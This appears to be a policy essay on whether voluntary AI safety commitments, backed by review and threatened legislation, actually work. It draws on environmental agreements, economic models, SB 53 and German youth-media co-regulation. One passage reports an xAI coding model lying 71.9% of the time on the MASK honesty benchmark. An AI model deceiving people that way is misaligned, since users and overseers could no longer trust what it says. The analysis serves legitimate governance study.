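# Voluntary AI safety commitments backed by review and the threat of law: does the arrangement work?

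## How the arrangement works and how to tell whether it succeeds

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm or an industry that the law does not require. Governments have long accepted such promises in place of legislation, often on the understanding that someone will check the results and a law will follow if they are poor. By 1996 the member states of the European Union had more than 300 such agreements on the environment alone, according to the European Environment Agency's *Environmental Agreements* (1997). Since 2023 governments have also accepted such promises from the companies that build the most capable AI models.

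In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control) and to place it in one of three tiers for each. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, objected that OpenAI had made three major releases since then without publishing any tiers, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the policies they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI answered that it was confident it complied with the law. It had published evaluations under an older internal policy, though the Midas Project says that policy has no assessment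 for loss of control.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a safety framework, a published policy on how it will judge and limit severe risks from its models. Fortune (2026) reported that California's SB 53 requires such a framework from large developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

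### From threat to law

The arrangement starts when a government announces or implies that it will legislate on a problem unless the industry deals with it. Firms then make a promise because they expect a law to cost them more, a calculation that economists have modelled. The government may also reward firms for joining, such as with lighter supervision or protection from certain penalties. Without a reward, a firm could benefit from the delay in legislation without promising anything. The British bird charity RSPB reviewed voluntary schemes and found that low participation undermined many of them and put the willing firms at a disadvantage, according to *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation*, an article from IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers.

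Next, the promise needs a measurable standard. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Whether or not that argument is valid, xAI had to make it because the promise included a specific number.

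A review is a planned check of whether firms have kept the commitment and whether it is still adequate. Reviewers need to check both because a developer could fully comply with a commitment that advances in its own technology have made inadequate. The trigger is the finding or event that, under the arrangement, should lead to binding rules. The statutory fallback is the law that then applies, or that the legislature can then adopt.

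The European Parliament, Council and Commission made these last parts a general rule in their *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), which a later agreement has replaced. Whenever a law left its details to industry, the legislators had to define in that law what would follow if the parties broke their agreement or the agreement failed. They could, for example, require the Commission to report after a set period and, "where necessary", to propose new legislation. That wording left the Commission to judge whether new legislation was needed. Renée Cordes reported that Commission officials at one point wanted a stronger power, to propose binding law automatically when an industry broke its word. Parliament and the Council could still have amended such a proposal or declined to pass it.

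A law can serve as a fallback even if no one wrote it with the promise in mind. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's general law on unfair business practices and nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public it had strict control over its experiments when it did not.

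### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

In ordinary regulation, the state sets rules that firms must obey, such as the charge on plastic bags in English shops. In pure self-regulation, the state stays out. *Regulated Self-Regulation as a Form of Modern Government* (Schulz and Held, 2001), a study for the German government, gives the German press as an example. In regulated self-regulation, which EU documents usually call co-regulation, industry bodies set or apply rules within limits fixed by law and under a public supervisor. Germany has protected minors from harmful broadcasts and websites in this way since 2003. Its legislators also required an evaluation of whether the system worked, as Baranowski (2008) explains in *Analysis of the Youth Media Protection System*.

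The usual argument for the combined form is that firms know more about their industry than the state does. Schulz and Held observed that the state knows less and less about the industries it regulates, while firms learn of new developments first-hand. A quarter of a century later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same argument for SB 53: the companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

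A bare threat of legislation is harder to classify. The Hans Bredow Institute's *Study on Co-Regulation Measures in the Media Sector* (2006) counted a system as co-regulation only if the industry's rules were legally connected to the state's and the state used power or money, not just publicity, to influence the result. Some of the scholars it surveyed put self-regulation under threat of legislation in a separate category, "coerced self-regulation". A group at Oxford disagreed, arguing that an industry that expects the state to step in already behaves as if someone were overseeing it.

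This distinction matters for AI because the threat of a law gives outsiders no powers until the law is passed. Outside observers thought Anthropic weakened several commitments when it revised its safety framework in May 2025, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no external body could object, demand reasons or impose consequences. SB 53 has since partly changed this in California. It requires companies to publish and follow a framework, but they still decide most of what goes into it. Under the European Commission's plans for environmental co-regulation, by contrast, legislators were to choose the objective, the deadline and the monitoring, according to edie's *Commission calls for businesses to self-regulate on environmental issues*.

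The method may also be wrong for this subject altogether. The EU's 2003 agreement ruled out both co-regulation and self-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. A risk of mass death would seem to fall under that exclusion.

### Three kinds of hardening

Hardening means making a voluntary commitment more specific, more verifiable or legally binding. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

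Clearer wording leaves less room for dispute over whether a company has kept its commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods.

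Under outside checking, someone other than the firm judges whether it kept its promise. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this, but Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state still has to strengthen the organisations that would do the evaluating.

Legal force means that a breach has consequences in law. SB 53 gives a developer's framework this force more or less regardless of how demanding the framework is. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini. If breaking a precise promise can cost a company $1 million, and nobody can prove the breach of a vague one, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to prefer vague promises. Without some minimum standard for the content of frameworks, legal force could well make them weaker.

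Companies can also withdraw a commitment. Anthropic at first promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. It later announced that it was replacing hard unilateral commitments of this kind with ones it considered more realistic. *Silent Revision* (2026) traces the change through successive versions of the text.

### Four tests

Whether an arrangement of this sort has worked depends on the answers to four questions:

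1. Additional effect: did firms do more than they would have done anyway?
2. Detection: did the review notice failure where there was failure?
3. Follow-through: did failure lead to binding rules, and how quickly?
4. Outcome: did the binding rules then improve matters?

Additional effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the promise. The European Environment Agency tried this for six agreements, picked partly because their reporting requirements were more complete than usual. Conditions had improved under some of them, but in most cases the data were too poor to compare the result with business as usual, so the agency could not credit the improvement to the agreement. The available evidence is mixed. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, cites an estimate that between 25% and 50% of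 the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing came from voluntary agreements and the measures that supported them. It also cites independent assessments in which firms cut their emissions but hardly went beyond business as usual, since they would probably have made the investments anyway. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a review built on new case studies, describes the environmental effectiveness of such approaches as "often questionable".

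How well reviewers can detect broken commitments depends on what they can see. Anyone can notice that a risk tier is missing from a public document, but a reviewer needs access to the developer's records, and probably to its models, to learn that the developer ran a test carelessly or left out a bad result. A clean report from someone without that access is therefore weak evidence that the developer kept its commitments.

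The time taken to follow through can be measured from the missed target or from the report of the miss, and if it is measured from the report, a slow review can hide years of delay. The expert advisers to the Hans Bredow Institute agreed that there was no valid and reliable way to measure the impact of complex regulatory systems empirically. The institute relied instead on documents and a survey, in which 76 of more than 270 experts had returned usable answers by the end of 2005. It also noted that regulators may hesitate to use very severe penalties for fear of side effects such as job losses, so a strict law can change little in practice.

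An invented case shows how the arrangement can pass some tests and fail others. The makers of gas heaters promise their government that within five years the share of new heaters that leak dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide will fall from 10% to 4%. They are already introducing a better burner, which would by itself cut the share to 5%. In year five, inspectors test a sample, find that the share is 5%, and report publicly that the makers missed the target. The arrangement has passed on detection but failed on additional effect. Parliament takes another four years to bring in a legal limit, and the share drops to 1%, so the follow-through is slow but the outcome is good.

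If the makers had promised 6% instead, the same heaters would have beaten the target. The inspectors would have reported success and no law would have followed, even though one new heater in twenty would still leak. Soft targets like this are common. Most schemes in the RSPB review had set unambitious targets, and many missed even those, according to IEMA.

In the version that ends with a law, the promise succeeded by the test of follow-through, since the miss led to a limit. Someone who counts the dangerous heaters sold in the meantime may disagree. If parliament could have passed the same law at the outset, the promise delayed the limit from year four to year nine. If parliament had neither the votes nor the measurements then, the failed promise may have supplied both and brought the law sooner. Choosing between these readings requires estimating when a law would have come without the promise,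 which is no easier than estimating what the firms would have done.

Real cases are even less clear-cut. Under a voluntary scheme, English retailers failed to cut the number of plastic bags they handed out. A compulsory charge followed, but only after charges had worked in Wales and Scotland, and that success may have mattered more than the voluntary scheme's failure. According to the RSPB, voluntary efforts to reduce the use of peat in compost had failed for two decades.

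The harm from waiting for a law can grow faster with AI models. OpenAI made three major releases within about four months of publishing its framework. At that rate, it would make about thirty-five in four years, the time between the finding and the law in the heater example.

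## Why firms make promises when a law is threatened

A firm that promises to limit a harm takes on a cost that no law yet imposes. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, explained why it might do so by asking what the firm can expect to pay if it refuses. They took the analysis further in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In its simplest form, the model has the firm accept a voluntary measure if

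cost of the measure ≤ probability of a law × cost of the law

Suppose a law would cost the firm 100, and the firm puts the probability of the law at 0.6. Refusing to make a promise then costs it 60 on average, so it will accept a promise that costs up to 60. If its estimate drops to 0.1, it will accept a cost of no more than 10, even though the harm is as bad as before. On this account, an AI developer that doubts Congress will ever pass a law on frontier models has little reason to promise much.

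Suppose the law would cut pollution by 50 tonnes, and each tonne would cost the firm 2 using the methods the law prescribes but only 1.2 if the firm chose the method. If the law has a 0.6 probability of passing, the government can expect an average cut of 30 tonnes by waiting for it. The firm's expected cost under the law is 60, so it would promise to cut up to 50 tonnes (60 divided by 1.2) to avoid the law. Any promise between 30 and 50 tonnes leaves both better off. If the probability is 0.1, the range is only 5 to about 8 tonnes.

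Segerson and Miceli found that this pattern holds generally. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but the amount of pollution it removes depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the firm may do as much as would be best for society. In the example, the whole gain comes from the firm's freedom to choose a cheaper method. Without that saving, the firm's limit would also be 30 tonnes and there would be nothing to bargain over. The OECD concluded in its 2003 review that the economic efficiency of voluntary approaches is generally low, so the saving may be small in practice.

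### Late laws and broken promises

The inequality ignores time, as does Segerson and Miceli's basic model, but adding it is simple. Firms care less about a cost the further off it is. If a firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, it will make a promise costing up to 37, instead of 60, when the law is five years away, and only up to 23 when the law is ten years away. If there is also a one in ten chance each year that the government drops its plan, the five-year limit falls to 22. A company in a close race with its competitors may discount the future much more steeply. At 30% a year, with no risk that the government drops its plan, the five-year limit is 16.

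The inequality also leaves out the possibility that the firm promises and then does nothing. Suppose the firm that accepted a promise costing 60 does nothing, and a review has an even chance of catching it. If the probability of a law is still 0.6 once the firm is caught, doing nothing costs it 30 on average, half the cost of keeping the promise. So a threat that is strong enough to make a firm promise can be too weak to make it follow through. A better review or a quicker law would help.

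Glachant (2004) modelled both of these weaknesses. In his model, the promise is not legally binding, and the polluter can lobby the legislature that would pass the law. A voluntary agreement never reaches the best level of protection for society, but it sometimes comes closer than the law would, because lobbying distorts the law as well. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that voluntary programmes may be popular because governments turn to them when political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible. If so, governments will often ask for promises when they have the least to threaten firms with.

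### Free riding

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so every firm benefits if the government drops it, including firms that did nothing to bring that about. Suppose ten firms each face a 60% chance of a law that would cost them 100 each, so each expects to lose 60. The government will hold off if the industry cuts its emissions by an agreed total, at a combined cost of 280.

If all ten firms take part, each pays 28. But one firm can drop out, pay nothing and still escape the law, as long as the other nine stay and pay 31 each. Others can do the same until five are left, paying 56 each. If one of those five left, the remaining four would have to pay 70 each, more than the 60 they each expect to lose, so they would drop out too. The firm that left first would then face the threat of the law again, so none of the five leaves.

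Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached a result of this kind for an industry that must hit a joint target or face an emissions tax. Despite free riding, some of the firms still have a reason to take part. But every firm would rather stay out while others take part, so they may all wait for someone else to go first. Segerson and Miceli concluded that free riding can make an agreement less likely. A weak threat reduces the chance of agreement further. If the threat has a probability of 0.1, each firm expects to lose only 10, and the agreement fails even if all ten are willing to share the cost.

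Firms can also free ride after signing. If the target is an industry average, like the carbon dioxide target European car makers accepted, a firm can do little and hope that the others make up the difference. Lenox (2004) observed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failure often fall on the whole industry, not just the firms responsible.

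### The chemical industry's programme

The best-known test of promises without penalties is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, but did not specify by how much. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

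*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires such facilities to report their toxic emissions, so figures exist for members and non-members, both before and after the programme began. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business, so that a large plant in a dirty line of business did not look bad for that reason alone.

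Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

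The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the comparison with non-members suggests that Responsible Care was not a success. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn critics' attention towards the firms outside it. They also raised a possibility more favourable to the members, who may have reported their emissions more fully at the start. If so, they would have looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy improvements left to make.

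The US nuclear industry had a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox thought such sanctions might explain the difference. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the comparison cannot isolate the regulator's effect.

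Responsible Care later became stricter. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outside parties now verified a compulsory security programme. Looking back in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a Tuck School of Business article, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

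### Getting a promise and getting it kept

Responsible Care faced no particular threat of legislation. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries that did. They found that the threat made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once the firms had averted the law, though, the government had less leverage over them, and how well each industry then performed depended on whether its market rewarded the promised behaviour. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, because the firms already had what they wanted from the promise, and keeping it could only add to their costs unless customers paid for it.

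A credible threat of law does not always lead firms even to make a promise. Niclas Meyer examined intermodal transport, in which goods travel by more than one means, such as ship and then rail. The industry considered the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and the EU institutions had comparatively strong control over the industry's own rule-making, but self-regulation still failed. This one failure does not overturn the general pattern.

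In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had committed to police themselves followed through. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

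Close inspection helped and explicit threats did not, possibly because threats bring in reluctant firms that will do as little as they can, while inspection makes it harder for any firm to get away with that. The study covered breaches of an existing law, so it is more directly relevant to whether firms keep their promises than to a government's decision to threaten a new law. It still gives reason to doubt that stronger threats will always lead to better conduct.

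Broader comparisons have found little effect from the promises themselves. Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues (2010) assembled an inventory of energy covenants, which are industry agreements on energy use, in 24 OECD countries between 1978 and 2006. After accounting for taxes, subsidies and standards, they found very little statistical evidence that covenants explained changes in energy efficiency, carbon dioxide emissions or the use of renewable energy. The estimate for Dutch manufacturing that the IPCC cited is more favourable, but both could be right. The Dutch figure also includes the effect of supporting measures, and a real effect in a few good schemes can be hidden in data for whole countries and sectors.

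*Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a research summary from Boston College, reports American evidence that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. If that holds more widely, some of what governments credit to promises comes from firms preparing for a law, and would have happened without the promises.

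The OECD's review argued that many voluntary approaches would perform better with a real threat of other measures behind them. Segerson (2018) reviewed the theory and evidence in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*. She noted that several scholars consider voluntary approaches most effective when accompanied by a strong threat, but that threats raise problems that do not arise when a government pays firms to pollute less. One such problem is that the effect of a threat depends on what firms expect the legislature to do.

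### Reputation, customers and staff

Firms also make promises for reasons that have little to do with legislation. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, observe that firms use agreements to lighten their regulatory burden, to develop environmental skills before their competitors do, and to show customers that they behave responsibly. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a monopolist that would let environmental quality slip if it sold to consumers only once, but may keep quality up to build a reputation if it sells to them repeatedly. This would help explain why some firms do more than environmental standards require.

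The chemical industry fits this account fairly well. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careless firm's accidents also hurt careful firms. Large firms and well-known firms had the most to lose, and King and Lenox found that they were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. (They measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name.) Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

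The threat of a law does not fully explain why firms make promises, because a promise can also help a firm's reputation. Suppose a firm puts the probability of a law at 0.1 and would pay up to 10 for a promise to avert it. If the promise is also worth 25 to the firm's reputation, the firm will pay up to 35. A costly promise is therefore poor evidence that a firm fears legislation. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a public that distrusts an industry is more likely to demand a law.

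Reputation is a weaker reason to keep a promise, at least where outsiders cannot see what the firm does. If customers cannot tell which members follow a code, all of them get the same credit for joining. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen" and pointed out that a trade association can protect its members by improving their public image instead of reducing pollution. A company that competes for researchers who care about safety may gain by making promises, and those researchers may notice a breach long before customers or other outsiders do. But they can put pressure on the company only if they are willing to object or leave, and outsiders may never hear of it.

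### Pledges in a race to build AI

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled promises between AI developers. In their model, developers are free to refuse to promise, and only those that promise and then cheat are punished.

In the model, two developers race through a series of rounds for a large prize. A developer that works safely pays a cost in each round. One that works unsafely avoids this cost and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but it loses everything it has gained if it has a disaster. The population contains 100 developers, and the less successful tend to copy the more successful. The paper calculates which strategies would prevail in the long run.

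In the model, without promises or penalties, the result depends on the probability of disaster. Two unsafe developers progress 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so unsafe work is better for the group on average when the chance of keeping the prize is above two-thirds, meaning the probability of disaster is below about 33%. When that probability is above about 78%, developers choose safety on their own. Between those two thresholds, they would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work still spreads.

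Han and colleagues modelled a regulator that penalised all unsafe work. When the penalty was effective and placed little burden on the punisher, it also suppressed much of the risk-taking at low probabilities of disaster, which their model counts as beneficial innovation. To avoid that, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance. They then let pairs of developers agree to work safely, and penalised only those who broke the agreement. Openly unsafe developers now prevailed where the risk was low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that made agreements, kept them and punished cheats prevailed. At higher risks, developers worked safely without any agreement. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made agreements and broke them.

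Agreements work in the middle range because the developers that offer them are careful only if the other developer also signs. A developer therefore cannot refuse to sign and then get ahead of a careful rival.

The penalties in the model are very heavy. In the main example, the speed of a developer that cheats falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a developer that works safely. When the penalty was halved, the institution did less to promote safety in the middle range. A $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would hardly slow a large developer. Developers and institutions in the model can also see who is cheating, which is the hardest part of the problem in practice.

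A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. In a disaster, the unsafe developer only loses its winnings, which is how a 30% chance of disaster can count as socially desirable. For the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses, the omitted harm is most of the damage. Including it would shrink the range in which unsafe work looks best, and might eliminate that range.

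Developers in the model sign because their rival will be careful in return. A company that makes a promise to a government gets no such assurance from its competitors. If the government punishes only broken promises, the company is safer not making one, unless signing brings some other advantage.

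## Legal protection for firms that join: German youth media protection

Since 2003, German law has largely protected broadcasters and websites from fines if they join a recognised self-regulator, an industry body whose decisions the law accepts, and follow its decisions. Firms must follow the legal limits on what minors may see whether or not they join. Joining mainly changes who judges them first. Some proposals for AI would protect developers from liability on similar terms.

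### The treaty and its supervisors

The rules are in the Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag (JMStV), a treaty between the sixteen German states that took effect on 1 April 2003. It covers broadcasting and online services, while a federal law covers films and games sold on discs and other physical media. Some content, such as child sexual abuse material and incitement to hatred, is banned even for adults. Ordinary pornography may not appear on television, but a website may offer it if only adults can access it. Violent films and other content that could harm children's development may appear if children of the age concerned will not normally come across them.

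The Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz (KJM), a commission of experts that acts for the state media authorities, supervises private broadcasters and online services. It decides whether a firm has broken the rules and what the consequences should be, and the media authority of the state concerned carries out the decision, according to the KJM's *About us* page. A separate body, jugendschutz.net, searches the internet for breaches.

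Television companies have a self-regulator called the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Fernsehen (FSF). Online services have the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Multimedia-Diensteanbieter (FSM), which the KJM recognised in 2005. The KJM must recognise any body that meets the treaty's conditions. The body's examiners must be independent and expert, many firms must fund it, and it must have rules on hearings, sanctions and complaints. These conditions address the incentive a self-regulator has to go easy on the firms that fund it.

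The KJM can withdraw recognition from a self-regulator whose decisions conflict with the law. According to the states' official commentary on the treaty (*Amtliche Begründung zum Staatsvertrag über den Schutz der Menschenwürde und den Jugendschutz*, published by Medienanstalt Hessen), withdrawal has the most lasting effect on a self-regulator of any measure, and the KJM should weigh each case with special care. Under the original treaty, recognition also expired after four years unless the KJM renewed it.

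### What the shield covers

For television, the protection applies to individual programmes. The broadcaster submits a film or episode to the FSF before showing it, and the FSF sets conditions, such as the earliest hour it may air. If the KJM later objects, it can act against the broadcaster only if the broadcaster ignored those conditions or the FSF exceeded its margin of judgement. This margin is the range of decisions the supervisor must accept even if it would have decided differently. A self-regulator exceeds it, for example, by misreading a legal term or getting the facts wrong.

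Programmes suitable from age 16 normally cannot air before 10 p.m., according to the FSF's *Frequently asked questions about youth media protection in Germany*. In an example from the official commentary, a self-regulator allows such a film at 9 p.m. If the self-regulator stayed within its margin of judgement, the authorities cannot act against the broadcaster. The earlier slot probably brings a larger audience, so this protection can be worth money even to a broadcaster that has never been fined.

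Online, firms are protected if they belong to a self-regulator or accept its statutes. The FSM usually judges material after it has been published, which is a weaker safeguard than the one for television, where examiners see programmes before they air.

Suppose a video site that is a member of the FSM posts a brutal fight scene in the afternoon, with no age check. Under the current treaty (published in Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's online collection of laws), jugendschutz.net first reports the clip to the FSM. If the FSM doesn't open proceedings within a week, jugendschutz.net informs the KJM. If it does, it hears the site, decides the case and gives its reasons in writing.

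Suppose the FSM decides that the clip is suitable from age 16 and tells the site not to show it before 10 p.m. The KJM would have rated it for adults only and required the site to wait until 11 p.m. If the FSM examined the right clip and applied the right legal test, the KJM cannot act against the site. If the FSM overlooked the worst half of the clip, the KJM can step in, and the site may have to pay a fine of up to €500,000. The protection would not apply if the clip were illegal to show to anyone, including adults.

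A site outside the system would have dealt with the authorities from the start. When the authorities accuse a firm of a breach, the treaty also requires them to tell it that it can join a self-regulator, and what the legal consequences are. The FSF describes the self-regulators as a "buffer" between the state and their members.

### The evaluation of 2007

The states and the federal government agreed from the outset to review the whole system within five years because, according to the commentary from Medienanstalt Hessen, they were trying something new. They scheduled a separate review of the shield after three years, so that a mistake would not put children at risk for five. The treaty also included a special right to terminate the shield while the rest stayed in force. This fallback is unusually precise, although a state still had to decide to use it.

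The Hans Bredow Institute, a media research institute in Hamburg, did the research for the main review and published the results in October 2007 as *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems*. Its researchers held a workshop with the organisations involved, interviewed experts, visited shops, placed test orders, and studied the supervisors' statistics, court rulings and academic literature. They also used a separate study of what parents, teenagers and education professionals thought of the rules. The institute set out to find shortcomings, so a long list of faults does not by itself mean that the system worked badly.

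The researchers found no structural problems at large electronics stores, specialist retailers or German mail-order firms, but they did find them in private sales on platforms such as eBay. These checks covered films and games on physical media, so they provide little evidence about the shield, which applies to broadcasting and the internet.

On legal protection, the institute concluded that firms and authorities had broadly accepted the new system after some early trouble. The margin of judgement had caused problems in individual cases, but all the parties thought its meaning was becoming clearer. Supervision of the internet had improved markedly. Before 2003, various state youth authorities had shared the task and dealt with only a few cases. The FSM's practice of first giving a firm the chance to correct a breach also seemed effective, though the institute wanted tangible penalties for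 especially serious first offences.

The institute was more critical of how the KJM supervised the self-regulators. This supervision is essential because the KJM gives up much of its power over individual firms under the shield. But the institute found that the treaty did not spell out the supervision sufficiently and that the KJM did not carry it out systematically. In its report for April 2005 to March 2007, the KJM said that the FSF's assessment did not differ significantly from its own in most of the cases submitted to the FSF (summarised in Evers 2007, *Second Report on Youth Protection in Broadcasting and Telemedia*). This is encouraging, but it is the KJM's own account, and its supervision was not systematic.

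The institute also thought that the KJM was crowding out self-regulation. Some of the KJM's guidelines were so detailed that the self-regulators struggled to develop their own rules, and it sometimes issued press releases on cases before the self-regulators had dealt with them. The KJM could well have intruded too much in individual cases and still have lacked an overall picture of how a self-regulator decided. Detailed guidelines might stop self-regulators from favouring the firms that fund them, but if the supervisor writes the detailed rules, the state gains little from the industry's superior knowledge.

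Sanctions could take more than a year, according to Baranowski's summary of the study. The KJM judged the cases, but the state media authorities still had to hear the firms and enforce the decisions, so more institutions were involved than before 2003. The KJM had also split its own administration between Erfurt and Munich.

Delay of this kind weakens the incentive to join. Suppose that a website outside the system has a 10% chance each year of a €50,000 fine, and that membership removes nine-tenths of this risk. Joining then saves the operator an average of €4,500 a year, enough to justify a €2,000 membership fee. If the authorities are so slow that the chance of a fine is only 2%, joining saves just €900, and the operator will stay out. The institute likewise argued that the system depends on membership having advantages, so firms that break the rules must have reason to fear prompt sanctions.

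The institute's harshest finding was that the treaty's provision on filter software had failed for the time being. The provision let a website offer material unsuitable for younger children if it programmed its pages so that a filter approved by the KJM could recognise them. The institute liked the idea because it gave the whole industry a reason to help develop such filters. But more than four years after the treaty took effect, the KJM had not approved any, and the institute questioned whether anyone could meet the KJM's conditions.

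Strict rules could also drive providers abroad. Their material might then be available in Germany with no barriers, leaving children less protected than under a milder rule. The institute did not count how many firms had left, but it pointed to a partial remedy for foreign material, which German law could hardly reach directly. The federal authority that lists harmful media kept a confidential list of foreign sites, and the large search engines that had signed a voluntary commitment under the FSM left those sites out of their results.

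### Eighteen years of amendments

The first major attempt at reform was an amendment that the state governments agreed on in 2010. It would have encouraged websites to label their content by age in a form that filters could read. Critics feared that it would burden bloggers and other small sites. Every state had to ratify the amendment, so it failed when the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia rejected it that December.

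In 2016 the states succeeded in passing further amendments. The self-regulators, instead of the KJM, now decide whether a filter is suitable, and they must recheck it at least every three years. The KJM can overrule an approval within three months, but only if the self-regulator exceeded its margin of judgement. A filter must also be as good at recognising content as the state of the art allows. One of the institute's suggestions combined a similar standard with shorter approvals and a duty to keep improving the software.

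This solution came nine years after the finding. The KJM's conditions may have been unrealistic, as the institute suspected, and the change may have removed a needless obstacle. Or the states may have dealt with the lack of acceptable filters by letting the industry's own bodies decide what was acceptable. Counting the approvals since 2016 would not show which explanation is right. Someone would have to test how well the approved filters work and find out how many families use them.

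The treaty now also gives the KJM remedies short of withdrawing recognition. Sozialministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, the text in force before the latest amendment, already allows the KJM to object to a single decision that exceeded the margin and demand that the self-regulator annul it. The KJM can also insist that a self-regulator perform its duties. On paper, these powers answer much of the criticism about supervision. But recognition no longer expires after four years, which removes one occasion when the KJM had to review a self-regulator's work as a whole.

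By then, the risks had also changed to include online conversations, which examiners cannot rate in advance as they can films. A 2021 reform of the federal Youth Protection Act therefore required services with user-generated content to build in precautions, such as complaint systems and parental controls. A federal agency supervises this duty. The approach is more flexible than rating each item, but its success is harder to measure, and firms may find it difficult to tell when they have done enough.

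The latest amendment, which the states adopted in December 2024, extends the treaty to operating systems. Operating systems that children commonly use must let parents set an age, and must then block apps unsuitable for that age. App stores must use a recognised self-regulator's automated rating system. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €2 million, four times the usual maximum.

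The same amendment settled a question the institute had raised in 2007, when the law left unclear whether the KJM or the FSM should judge if a website's age check was good enough. In its annual report for 2024, the FSM wrote that self-regulators would gain official authority to assess such systems, and that it expected the new rules to take effect on 1 December 2025, eighteen years after the institute raised the question.

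### The same model for social networks

Germany also tried the model on social networks, this time after a purely voluntary commitment had failed. In 2015 the justice ministry formed a task force of companies and civil society groups. The networks promised to make hateful posts easy to report, to judge reported posts by German criminal law, and to review and delete most of them within 24 hours.

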